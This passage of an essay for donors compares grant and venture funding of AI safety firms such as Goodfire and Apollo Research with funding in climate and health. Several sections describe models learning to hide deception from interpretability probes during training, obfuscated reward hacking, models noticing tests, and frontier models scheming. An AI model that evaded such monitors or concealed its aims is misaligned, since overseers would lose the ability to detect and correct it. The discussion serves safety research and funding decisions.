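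Most of these investors would never have given that money to charity, though. The comparison that matters to a donor is what their own money would otherwise have funded, and $500,000 put into the seed round would have funded less than two researcher-years. Grantmakers would also have struggled to match the larger rounds at the time. The $50 million round was nearly a tenth of what the 13 funders in the first section gave in 2025. By 2026 they could match them, since Coefficient's grant to Resolution is slightly larger than Goodfire's latest round.

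Goodfire launched its first product, Ember, in December 2024. Ember uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate "features". A feature often corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as sarcasm or a request for code. Customers can turn a feature up or down to change what the model writes, or use it to trigger an alert. Early partners included the Japanese technology company Rakuten, the testing firm Haize Labs and Apollo Research.

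Sales of Ember can't account for the company's $1.25 billion valuation. Contrary Research gives a top price of $1.90 per million tokens (pieces of text) and a limit of 50,000 tokens per minute for each organisation. A customer that used Ember continuously at that limit would pay about $50,000 a year. At seven to ten times revenue, roughly the multiple for Alice, the valuation would require annual sales of about $125–180 million, or at least 2,500 such customers.

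By February 2026 Goodfire was instead working closely with a few partners on what it calls a model design environment, which is used to shape and monitor models and to find out what scientific models have learned. Goodfire identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model built by the company Prima Mente. It also works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research nonprofit.

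The scientific work wasn't part of Ho's original motive, but it isn't obviously a distraction. Biologists can check an interpretation of a DNA model against what they know about genomes, so Goodfire learns whether its methods work. But DNA models don't conceal aims, so a method could become very good at reading them and still miss an aim that a language model conceals.

Goodfire also publishes research more directly relevant to safety. In June 2026 it described a way to detect when a model has noticed that it is being tested. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that releases fully open models, reported in September that Goodfire had used its tools to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes. A lab could use such a method to find out why a model had learned to flatter or deceive.

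The research that attracted the most attention came from Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes how he re-examined a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats, apparently because it was detecting a V shape that they share. For years, people have taken neurons that respond to unrelated things as a sign that networks are too tangled to understand.

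Chris Potts of Stanford considered the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that people can so far explain under 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a later Goodfire study that offers firmer evidence from language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to have one main function. The findings are public, so other teams can test them, but nobody outside the labs can tell whether they hold for models with secret designs.

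### The dispute over training

The most serious criticism of Goodfire concerns its plan to use interpretability while a model is still in training. Many safety researchers would rather save it for checking fully trained models for signs of deception. The results would then be informative because the training hadn't targeted those signs.

Suppose a lab has a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and detects when the model is making something up. If the lab trains the model to avoid triggering the probe, the model can learn to stop making things up, or to make them up in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe isn't triggered in either case. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution episode with Balsam and McGrath, connects this worry to OpenAI's research on obfuscated reward hacking, in which a model under similar pressure learned to hide its intentions.

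Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models the lab might train would be deceptive, and an exam whose tools were not used in training catches 90 of them, so ten get through. If training with those tools lowers the exam's catch rate to 30%, the lab is worse off unless the training also cuts the number of deceptive models from 100 to about 14. It might, but the lab would have trouble finding out, because the training would have weakened the exam it would use to check.

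McGrath answers these objections in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). One answer is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes text, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe measures the copy's internal activity. Changes to the internals of the model in training can't hide hallucinations from the probe, because the probe measures only the frozen copy. Goodfire used this method to halve one model's hallucinations. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

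This is good evidence about hallucinations but weaker evidence about deception, because people can check a false statement against the facts, while a well-hidden aim may leave nothing to check. A model can still learn to write text that the frozen copy misreads.

McGrath's other answer is to avoid working against the training process. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Deleting the pirate part of each update fails because the model learns the slang another way. McGrath says other methods let the trainer choose what a model learns from each example, and eventually wants a second model to make these choices according to written principles. Goodfire's current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours.

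McGrath concedes that using interpretability for both training and testing creates "a real tension". The proposed solution is to use less resource-intensive tools in training and reserve different, more resource-intensive ones for testing. How well this works depends on how different the tools are. If they share an assumption about how models store concepts, a model that has learned to evade detection by one set may also evade the other, a limitation McGrath accepts. All the solutions are still hypothetical, and McGrath wants extensive tests before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

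Other interpretability researchers defend the work as a normal part of safety research. They point out that nobody yet knows how easily training breaks these tools, or whether the tools are good enough to serve as a test. This seems like a good reason to do the experiments, but it doesn't settle whether a company with $207 million of investors' money should decide when the results are good enough.

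### A possible sale

Critics also wondered where Goodfire's profits would come from, if not from the labs that train the most powerful models. Goodfire's leadership thought those labs were poor customers because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive use, and each could soon build the tools itself. The critics replied that a lab was more likely to buy the company than its products.

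Their prediction nearly came true within the year. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks about an acquisition or a partnership and reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

At a $5 billion valuation, investors in the February round would have made four times their money in less than a year. If the seed and second rounds each sold 20% of the company and the third sold 12%, a donor who put $500,000 into the seed round would still own about 1%, worth $50 million. That is most of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give away in 2026. But the donor's money probably did little for Goodfire, since a large venture firm was leading the round. Nearly all the investment's value would come from what the proceeds could later fund.

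A sale to OpenAI might help or harm safety. OpenAI had just found out that it didn't understand its own models well enough, so better tools could do more good there than at almost any other customer. But if OpenAI kept the tools to itself, other labs would benefit much less. OpenAI could also use them in training before anyone had solved the exam problem. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh these effects against the price.

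### Apollo Research

Apollo started in 2023 as a project under a fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave it startup funding that June and later added $2,178,700 for general support, enough for about seven researcher-years. In December 2024 Apollo was still asking for donations.

By then Apollo Research had produced some of the best-known research in the field. According to its *About Apollo*, in 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published the first evidence that frontier models can scheme (covertly pursue aims their developers don't share), and in 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major labs and studied with OpenAI how to train models not to scheme. Donors funded this work before investors arrived. It is hard to see who else would have, since hardly anybody was buying tests for scheming in 2023.

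In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said it was doing so because demand for its research and tests was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet, safety work needed to happen on a much larger scale, and it expected a large market that it wanted to help shape. Marius Hobbhahn adds in *The case for AGI safety products* that computing could become Apollo's largest expense within a few years.

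The venture firm Fifty Years led Apollo's seed round, and Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic, Safe AI Fund and several individuals also invested. Apollo hasn't published the amount, so we can't say what a grant of the same size would have bought. But the round was oversubscribed, so no single investor can claim much credit for what Apollo does with the money.

The new company had to buy the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. This protects donors, because a charity can't simply give its assets to private owners. The nonprofit plans to spend its remaining money on related work, such as the science of scheming, so the grants worked a little like recoverable grants. If donors had paid $5 million for research valued at $1 million, for example, a fifth of their money would be available for charity again. The price probably didn't cover everything the donors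 had paid for, since anyone can use published research for free and a charity can't sell its researchers' experience.

Apollo's product monitors AI coding agents, which write and run software on their own. Apollo keeps the product team separate from its researchers, and donors still pay for part of the research and governance work. It also reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of rapid AI progress. Mission directors now hold one of three votes and would hold two of six on a six-member board. They can argue against a bad decision and warn people about it, but they can't block it alone.

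So far the research doesn't seem to have suffered. In autumn 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some dangerous behaviour, and that outside testers need to work inside the labs with the same access as employees. In November it began a trial at OpenAI, where six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. They will publish two reports, and may explain what the reports can't establish.

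The trial is only two person-years of work, and it depends on OpenAI's cooperation. Still, few purely commercial testers would insist on publishing what they find at a client. If the reports include something OpenAI would have preferred to keep private, they will be strong evidence that a company can stay independent of the labs it works with. Eleven months is too short to see whether the monitoring business will pull staff away from such work, and Apollo doesn't seem to publish how it divides its budget between the two.

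Luthien, the AI control project from Catalyze Impact's cohort, also became a public benefit corporation in 2026, but for more practical reasons. It had joined Seldon Lab's programme, which requires a for-profit structure, grants arrived too slowly, and US tax authorities had not yet approved it to receive tax-deductible donations. Its conversion therefore doesn't show that it had customers waiting, and a donor who preferred it as a nonprofit might have kept it one with a quick grant.

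### Conjecture

Conjecture tried the same approach as Apollo four years earlier, in 2022. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started it in London as a company that would do alignment research and fund it with revenue from products. Its early investors included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Stripe's founders Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. According to an anonymous critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023, Conjecture had raised about $10 million. The same amount in grants would have paid for about 33 researcher-years.

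The company published most of its technical alignment research in its first year. One paper proposed a geometric way to describe what neurons do. A December 2022 report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features in artificial data. Interpretability researchers at several labs later adopted the method, and it became the basis of Goodfire's Ember.

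Conjecture changed direction in February 2023, when it announced a plan for "cognitive emulation": building AI that reasons in humanlike steps that people can follow, instead of trying to explain systems that nobody understands. It also sold a transcription tool called Verbalize. Leahy became a prominent campaigner against the race to build superintelligence. In December 2024 the company set out a roadmap for "cognitive software", meaning AI applications built from parts that people can inspect.

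Conjecture's change of agenda is the largest among the four companies, but commercial pressure doesn't seem to explain it. Its transcription customers hadn't asked for cognitive emulation. The founders had concluded that interpretability wouldn't succeed in time and that their new plan was safer. Their investors didn't stop them and, as far as outsiders can tell, didn't push them into it. According to the 2023 critique, the research was weak for the money, which is a complaint about quality rather than purpose. A grantmaker with the same complaint could have declined to renew, but Conjecture's investors had already paid.

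### Elicit

Ought began as a nonprofit that studied whether people or AI systems can answer a hard question by splitting it into small parts that others can check, an approach called factored cognition. If this works, people might be able to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for any one person to judge. Open Philanthropy gave Ought about $3 million between 2018 and 2020, enough to fund about ten researcher-years.

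Ought then built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. In 2022 Ought's staff argued that developers should train AI by rewarding good reasoning steps rather than good final results, because a system rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways nobody wanted. Ought intended Elicit to show that the safer method could also make a useful product.

Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation in September 2023, with a $9 million seed round led by Fifty Years, which later led Apollo's. It raised $22 million more in February 2025. Researchers and companies pay for subscriptions, for example to speed up systematic reviews, which collect all the evidence on a medical question. The two rounds' combined $31 million would have paid for about 103 researcher-years.

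Elicit is the clearest case of grants first and equity later, and the order made sense. No investor would have paid for experiments on factored cognition in 2018, and once there was a product that people wanted, donors had little reason to keep paying for it. Donors lost the alignment research, since Elicit now publishes mainly on how well its product works. But Ought had already turned from general experiments to building a product while donors were still its only funders. Better reasoning may yet help with AI safety, though Elicit's customers mostly use the product for other things.

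### The same researchers under both kinds of funding

| | Goodfire | Apollo Research | Conjecture | Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First money | A small career grant, then venture funds | Grants | Private investors | Grants to Ought |
| What customers buy | Tools to understand and shape models | Tests and agent monitoring | Transcription, later AI software | Research subscriptions |
| Main safety research | Interpretability | Scheming and evaluations | Interpretability, mostly in 2022 | Factored cognition, mostly at Ought |
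| Change of aims | Added training methods and scientific discovery | Added a product | From interpretability to new kinds of AI system | From alignment experiments to a research assistant |
| Known equity | $207 million | Not published | About $10 million by 2023 | $31 million |
| Same sum in grants | 690 researcher-years | Unknown | 33 researcher-years | 103 researcher-years |

Nobody can observe how the same team would have done with the other kind of funding. Goodfire might have published more as a nonprofit, or it might have run out of money in 2025. The four companies also differ in their founders, fields and starting years, and any of these could have affected their results more than funding did.

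One group of researchers worked on the same method with grant funding and then at a venture-funded company, which comes close to a direct comparison. Sharkey and Braun left Conjecture in 2023 and helped to start Apollo, then a grant-funded project. There they worked with Lucius Bushnaq and others on a way to break down a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into separate mechanisms, and published it in January 2025. All three then moved to Goodfire, where they published an improved version that June. McGrath's essay lists the improved version among the techniques that Goodfire needs for its plans.

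The same people followed a similar line of research at a venture-backed company, a nonprofit and another venture-backed company, and published their results at all three. The type of funding seems to have mattered less here than who the researchers were. But this is only one case, and the researchers chose their employers, presumably in part because each would let them do this work. The case also complicates Apollo's story, because Apollo lost much of its interpretability research while it was still funded by grants. Someone who looked only at Apollo's work before and after 2026 might have blamed its investors for that loss.

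### Whether safety companies usually abandon their aims

Anthropic started as a safety company and now builds some of the most capable models in the world. The critics mentioned earlier, who think safety companies almost always end up making things worse, cite it as the clearest case of a company joining the race it was worried about. Those who reply that the examples are too few also bring up Anthropic, and its defenders point out that its position has given weight to its calls for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

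Anthropic's history is weaker evidence about companies like Apollo than either side assumes. Anthropic planned from the start to train large models so that it could study safety on them. OpenAI, the other common example, was never mainly a safety company. A startup that sells tests or monitors faces different temptations and would have to change a great deal before it could speed up AI development as much as a frontier lab does.

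The four companies in the table can't settle the question either, partly because the answer depends on what counts as abandoning an aim. None has openly given up on making AI safer, so a strict count is zero. Conjecture and Elicit have both largely stopped the alignment research that they or their parent began with, so a looser count is two. The strict count suggests that abandonment isn't very common, since a count of zero would occur only about 6% of the time if half of all safety companies eventually abandoned their aims. The looser count suggests that it isn't rare, since a count of two or more would occur about 5% of the time if a tenth did.

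The four companies are also young. By December 2026 they had existed as companies for a combined total of about 11 years. If each had a 15% chance per year of abandoning its aims, about 80% of such companies would do so within a decade, but there would still be about a one-in-six chance that none of these four had done so yet. Their good record so far, on the strict count, therefore doesn't rule out that most of them will eventually abandon their aims.

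Surviving companies are also easier to find. A company that raises $150 million announces it, while one that runs out of money or slowly turns into an ordinary software firm may leave only an old website. Some of those failed companies probably kept to their mission and closed because of it, while others dropped it without anyone noticing. A list of well-known companies omits both kinds, so it is hard to tell whether the list overstates or understates how often venture-backed companies keep to their mission.

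Donors can reasonably worry about safety companies going wrong without knowing how often it happens, because the size of the harm also matters. If nine companies each do one unit of good and a tenth does 20 units of harm by helping a lab train a model that hides its aims, the ten together do 11 units of net harm, even though 90% of them succeeded. The sceptics' best argument is therefore about particular products rather than companies in general. It applies with some force to Goodfire's training methods, which could do a lot of good or could damage the tools people need to check the results, but it hardly applies to Elicit's literature searches.

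There are too few examples to generalize from, but that doesn't show that the risk is small. Donors therefore have to judge each company by what it sells, who controls it and what it has published since it took venture money. On that evidence, Apollo's first year looks good. The reports from its trial at OpenAI will be better evidence about its independence than its charter is.

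## Evidence from climate and global health investing

Four alignment companies are too few to show how often venture money and a safety mission are compatible, but climate and global health have much longer records. For decades, both fields have used grants, concessionary investments and ordinary venture money to fund goods that markets underprice. A factory that cuts its emissions gets little of the benefit, and a poor family can't pay what it costs to develop a vaccine. AI safety has a similar problem, because most of the people a safer model protects will never buy it.

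The fields also differ in ways that affect which lessons carry over:

| | Climate | Global health | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Doses delivered, deaths prevented | No agreed measure of reduced risk |
| Time available | Decades, with growing damage | Decades, with deaths every year | Possibly only a few years |
| Buyers | Utilities, industry, households | Mostly governments and aid agencies | AI labs, companies that deploy AI, a few governments |
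| Government demand | Large but unstable | Large | Small so far |

### The clean-energy bust

Venture firms put over $25 billion into clean-energy startups from 2006 to 2011. According to Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, less than half of it came back. An earlier version of the study, by Gaddy, Sivaram and O’Sullivan (2016), estimates what investors in a company's A round (usually its first large round) got back for each dollar:

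| Type of company | Money back per dollar |
|---|---|
| Energy software | about $3.50 |
| Finance for solar farms and similar projects | 25 cents |
| Consulting, recycling and other services | 20 cents |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |

The companies built on new science did badly for four reasons. They needed more than the three to five years that venture firms like to wait. They also needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while the technology was still unfinished. They sold into commodity markets with very thin margins, and utilities and industrial companies rarely wanted to acquire them. Medical startups are also slow and expensive, but drug companies often acquire them before their products are ready.

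These estimates are rough. Gaddy and colleagues used public data, assumed that A-round investors owned 12% of each company at exit, and mostly counted a company as worthless if it had raised no money for three years. A single company can also change the results a lot. Nest, a thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion, increased the yearly return on 2010's investments from minus 23% to 45%.

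Most safety startups sell software, so donors have little reason to expect losses on this scale. Clean-energy companies couldn't find anyone to acquire them, but the risk with a good safety company is that an AI lab may buy it to keep its methods for itself. Unlike most safety startups, those working on hardware verification need new chips, long development and government customers, so a donor should expect returns more like those of a solar startup and may do better with a grant.

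The losses also don't show that the money did no good or that the mission failed. A glut of cheap Chinese panels helped to ruin American solar companies, but cheap panels were good for the climate. Rozmaryn (2026) reports in *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015* that the cost of large-scale solar power fell by roughly 90% between 2010 and 2023. A safety startup could fail in the same way if an AI lab gave away an excellent monitor. Its investors would lose their money, but they would also need it less, because less of the safety problem would remain. Such an investment pays best when the problem is still unsolved, which partly offsets the tendency of AI startups to pay out when donors already have plenty to give.

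Climate investing has since become mainstream, and general technology investors now supply much of the money. Rozmaryn cites estimates that climate-specialist funds will raise less than $1 billion in 2026, down from more than $10 billion in 2021, even though investment in clean-energy startups reached a three-year high in 2025. The decline in specialist funding most affects early companies working on breakthroughs. A similar split seems likely in AI safety, with ordinary investors concentrating on agent security and leaving work that has no customers to donors.

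A new buyer can also rescue a technology that investors have given up on. The owners of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut its working reactor in 2019 because it couldn't compete. Five years later, Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years. A law requiring outside tests of frontier models could similarly rescue a struggling testing company by creating demand that no investor could create alone.

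### What a small grant does for a young company

The best evidence on grants to startups comes from the US Department of Energy. Its small-business programme, which takes no shares in the companies it funds, gives them up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to prove a concept. Winners can then apply for $1 million more.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies that narrowly won the first grant with companies that narrowly missed it. Each competition has a topic, such as solar-powered desalination, and typically draws about ten companies, of which one or two win. Officials rank the applicants, and a separate office decides how many will win. The officials don't know where the cut-off will fall, so they can't place a favourite just above it. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should therefore be similar, so the grant probably explains any later difference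 between them.

Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version of the study, found that the grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture money from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. At $150,000 a grant, the programme spent about $1.7 million for each additional company that raised venture money, and about $1.4 million for each additional company with revenue. Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), found that winners had 15% more revenue and 19% more employees than they would otherwise have had.

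Howell's evidence suggests that companies benefited from the money itself, rather than from investors treating the award as a sign of quality. The officials' rankings didn't predict which companies would succeed, so a sensible investor would have learned nothing from the award. Companies seem to have used the money to build and test prototypes that investors could judge for themselves. Oscilla Power, a wave energy company, won a testing grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Santoleri et al. found the same pattern in a European programme, where companies that received a "quality stamp" but no money did no better afterwards.

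The $1 million grants achieved much less. Howell's summary of this research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports no measurable effect apart from a small one on patents. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for the larger grant, and these were disproportionately companies that had raised venture capital. The first-stage grants also did less for companies that had already won several. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* adds that grants had no measurable effect on natural gas and coal companies, probably because they could raise money anyway.

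For AI safety, the main lesson is that a small grant can pay for evidence that others need before they invest. This supports career grants and the six-month exploration period that Hobbhahn proposes. Howell found larger effects when venture money was scarce, which suggests that the effect will be small where money is plentiful. In 2026, a company that protects AI agents from hackers is closer to the coal company than to Oscilla. The finding about larger grants shouldn't put donors off large grants to nonprofits, which can't turn to venture investors instead.

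A safety donor also can't treat venture funding as success. If investors would push a company towards more profitable but less useful work, doubling its chance of raising their money could do harm. Howell measured company outcomes, not emissions. The energy grants may also stimulate innovation by other firms, as Cohen et al. (2026) argue. A comparison of winners and losers would miss most of that benefit, and it would understate the grants' effect if the losers benefited too.

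The uninformative rankings are a warning to grantmakers. Energy officials had written reviews from outside experts and still couldn't predict commercial outcomes, which are easier to observe than a fall in catastrophic risk. The US Air Force found one way around this problem by running open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought it needed, alongside competitions on narrow topics. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. This is a good reason for safety funders to keep some calls open, even if they also publish lists of projects they want.

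### Breakthrough Energy Ventures and the half-gigaton test

Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which Bill Gates founded with other wealthy investors, tries to be more patient than the funds that lost money in the bust. Breakthrough Energy lists three tests for a company. It must have technology that could cut greenhouse gases by at least 500 million tonnes a year (about 1% of the world's emissions), be able to attract other investors, and fill a critical gap. Breakthrough's 2023 account argues that there is too little time to spend money on a company that can abate only a small amount, even if its technology is certain to work.

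The test measures potential, not expected results. The fund has invested in more than 130 companies, and if each cut half a gigaton, the total would exceed the world's emissions. But anyone can still check a company against the number. Fervo Energy, one of the fund's companies, drills deep wells to make electricity from hot rock. Blum (2026) reports in *Fervo brings the first, next-gen geothermal power to the grid* that Fervo's plant in Utah delivered its first power in September and could grow to 900 megawatts. If the full plant ran 90% of the time and replaced gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would save about 2.8 million tonnes a year. Fervo would need roughly 175 such plants to reach half a gigaton.

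Nobody can do that calculation for a company that detects deception in AI models. Suppose one expert thinks its product would remove a tenth of a 5% risk of catastrophe, while another thinks it would remove a hundredth of a 0.5% risk. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, and no measurement taken next year will show which is right. A safety fund can still ask the question behind the test, which is how much of a particular threat would remain if the company succeeded completely. This would at least exclude companies that would hardly reduce the threat even if they succeeded.

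Fervo also shows how uncertain financial returns can be. It went public in May 2026 in the largest clean-energy share offering ever. Its value soon passed $10 billion, then fell to about $5 billion. Early investors often can't sell for about six months after an offering, so a donor with a stake might have been unable to sell before it lost half its value.

Breakthrough Energy Ventures' *Investor Update 2026* (2026) reports that its companies have raised about ten dollars for every dollar it invested. The fund picks companies partly for their appeal to other investors, so this ratio isn't evidence of additionality. The update promises "venture-scale returns" from products that can compete without permanent subsidies, but doesn't mention the half-gigaton test. The omission may only reflect the update's intended audience, but a donor to a safety fund would have good reason to ask about a similar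 one.

Patient investors can also stop investing. Breakthrough's separate Catalyst fund raised more than $1 billion to help build first-of-their-kind projects, but stopped making new investments after backing ten startups, according to Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026). US climate policy had become unfavorable to such companies. A safety startup that relies on future regulation takes a similar political risk, and may have less time to wait for the next government.

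### Prime Coalition's additionality test

Prime Coalition, an American charity, invests donors' money in climate companies and takes additionality more seriously than almost any other investor. Breitenfellner and Gohm (2025) observe that people who assess green investments often overlook additionality, partly because it is hard to establish what would have happened without the investment and partly because financial institutions avoid complexity that might slow the flow of money.

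Under the criteria in Prime Coalition's *Catalytic Investing*, a company needs the potential to cut emissions significantly, a business model that suits its climate goals, and a low chance of getting enough support, or the right kind, from conventional investors. Prime calls the last criterion a "but for" test, meaning that the company couldn't reach its climate goals but for money from people who put impact first. The law would let a public charity use a looser test, but Prime's *Additionality in theory and practice* explains that it chose the strictest version, partly to match the needs of its philanthropic partners.

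Prime also separates the commercial and charitable judgements that a mission-focused fund has to make. Azolla Ventures, a $239 million fund that grew out of Prime's work, invests equal amounts of charitable and commercial money, about $2 million at a time. Azolla's managers judge whether a company could succeed commercially, while Prime judges its climate potential and whether it needs charitable money, according to ImpactAlpha's *Prime Coalition’s Azolla Ventures raises $239 million to catalyze climate capital*. This means that managers who have spent weeks pursuing a deal don't decide alone whether the company could raise money elsewhere.

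This lesson applies to AI safety almost unchanged, because the test is about money rather than tonnes. The main obstacle is cost. A careful assessment that cost $20,000 would equal 1% of a $2 million investment but 20% of Safe AI Fund's usual $100,000. A small fund could instead ask someone who isn't working on the deal to check the founders' other offers.

*Catalytic capital is a surgical tool to fill capital gaps*, an ImpactAlpha article by Prime's team, argues that funding gaps often come from a mismatch between what a company needs and what investors' rules allow, not just from a shortage of money. That describes AI safety in 2026 well, since money is plentiful but many investors can't back a testing firm that will stay small.

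Prime Coalition says its $100 million of charitable money attracted $2.2 billion of outside investment, or $22 for every dollar, but this probably overstates how much new money it brought to climate work. Even if none of the companies it funded would have survived without Prime, some of the later money came from climate investors such as Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which would probably have put it into other climate companies. If 90% of the $2.2 billion would have gone to climate work anyway, Prime brought in $220 million of new money, which is still $2.20 for every charitable dollar.

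### The Gates Foundation's shares and guarantees

Climate investors usually back products that customers will eventually want to buy, while global health donors have more often had to also secure buyers for the products they fund.

In 2009 the Gates Foundation set aside $400 million for investments, and it has since expanded the programme several times. It buys shares in biotechnology companies, mostly as program-related investments, and in return the companies promise to work on diseases of the poor and to sell the resulting products at affordable prices in poor countries. In 2015 it put $52 million into CureVac, a German company developing messenger RNA vaccines. In 2019 it bought $55 million of shares in CureVac's rival BioNTech, which agreed to work on HIV and tuberculosis.

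The BioNTech shares cost about $18 each and traded above $400 at their peak in 2021, because the company had developed a Covid vaccine with Pfizer. CureVac's first Covid vaccine was only about 48% effective, and the company never sold it. Neither company has yet brought an HIV or tuberculosis vaccine to market. So the foundation's best return came from a product it hadn't invested to develop, and is almost no evidence of whether its money achieved its purpose. A safety donor could likewise profit from a company's success in drug discovery and learn almost nothing about whether the investment made AI safer.

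The access promises are the more useful model for a safety investor because they would still have value if the shares became worthless. Critics object that the foundation influences health policy while owning shares in companies that those policies affect. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's plan to donate its equity to a malaria charity largely resolves this concern.

The foundation also guarantees sales. From 2013, it and several partners promised Bayer that buyers in poor countries would take 27 million contraceptive implants over six years, and Bayer cut the price from $18 to $8.50. The guarantors would have owed about $230 million if nobody had bought any, but nothing if buyers took them all, in which case the lower price saved buyers more than $250 million. Purchases rose sharply, but health workers had more training in inserting implants than in removing them, and some women struggled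 to get theirs removed.

A volume guarantee works when a product already exists, many people want it, and making more of it lowers the cost per unit. Safety software rarely meets these conditions, since another copy costs almost nothing. Chips that report their location fit much better. A donor who guaranteed sales of the first 100,000 could help a manufacturer justify a production line before any government had placed an order.

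### Sharing investors' losses

In 2013 the Gates Foundation and JPMorgan Chase launched the Global Health Investment Fund, which raised $108 million for drugs, vaccines and tests that were close to completion. Its backers included governments, foundations, drug companies and ordinary investors. The Gates Foundation and the Swedish aid agency agreed to bear the first 20% of any loss and half of the rest, so they would have covered 60% of a total loss.

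The fund helped pay for a cheaper cholera vaccine from the Korean company EuBiologics, and for moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness that American regulators approved in 2018. Both products reach people who need them. But the fund can't show how many of its investors would have stayed away without the guarantee, and donors carried much of the risk for institutions that could have afforded the losses.

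Under the same terms, if a safety fund returned 70 cents on the dollar, the guarantors would pay 25 cents and investors would lose only five. Even this much protection might not attract many venture investors. US tax credits for angel investors also make losses less painful. According to NBER's summary of research by Howell and others, the credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but didn't lead to more high-tech companies or jobs. Some of the investments would have happened anyway, and professional investors hardly responded. One explained, "I’m more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss."

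The health fund mostly financed products near the end of development, which were likely to bring a modest gain but not a huge one. A loss guarantee therefore suits a loan to a testing company with signed contracts better than a seed investment in a team that could either build a billion-dollar company or fail completely.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

Pneumococcal disease, which includes pneumonia and meningitis, killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against it. This advance purchase commitment worked as follows:

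- A manufacturer promised to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
- Its share of the $1.5 billion matched its share of the 200 million doses that donors hoped to buy each year.
- The money paid for an extra $3.50 per dose on early sales, until the manufacturer had used up its share.

A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, could therefore earn an extra $225 million. This money covered the higher price on about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the company's ten-year supply. An independent committee decided which vaccines met the standard, and the buyers owed nothing for a vaccine that fell short or that no country wanted.

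GSK and Pfizer signed up in 2010, and the first children received the vaccine that year. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and that the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Dividing the $1.5 billion subsidy by 700,000 gives about $2,100 per life, but this leaves out the basic price of the vaccine and the cost of delivering it. It also assumes none of the children would have been vaccinated otherwise. If a third of the lives were saved because of the commitment, the subsidy alone cost about $6,400 per life.

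Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, criticised the programme for subsidising two large companies that already earned billions from these vaccines in rich countries. The vaccines were nearly finished when the donors made their promise, so the money paid mainly for factories and lower prices rather than invention. Competition also came late, as the Serum Institute of India qualified only at the end of 2019, when it offered doses for $2.

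AI safety lacks most of what made this work for vaccines. Regulators already knew how to test a vaccine, and governments had an alliance, Gavi, that could buy and distribute it. A promise to buy a test for deception would need a standard that nobody can yet write, as an earlier section explained. The first doses also came three years after the pledges, and a donor who expects transformative AI around 2030 would use up most of the remaining time waiting that long. The approach is more promising for work that engineers can check today, such as securing model weights against a fixed set of attacks or verifying a chip's location.

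### Compartamos

Microfinance, or small loans to poor people, has received every kind of funding discussed so far. Brest and Born recount in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that donors first paid for experiments such as the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, then offered cheap loans and equity, and finally ordinary investors put in money. Brest and Born call this a generally positive story with a dark side, because lenders that attract investors may adopt practices that compromise their social purpose.

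The Mexican lender Compartamos began as a charity in 1990 and became a company in 2000. It grew from about 60,000 clients to more than 600,000 by 2007, when its owners, who had invested about $6 million, sold 30% of the shares to the public for about $450 million. Investors wanted far more shares than were on offer. The sale raised no money for the company, which had funded its growth largely with profits from loans that cost borrowers close to 100% a year, including tax. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen, compared such lenders to the loan sharks that microfinance was supposed to replace.

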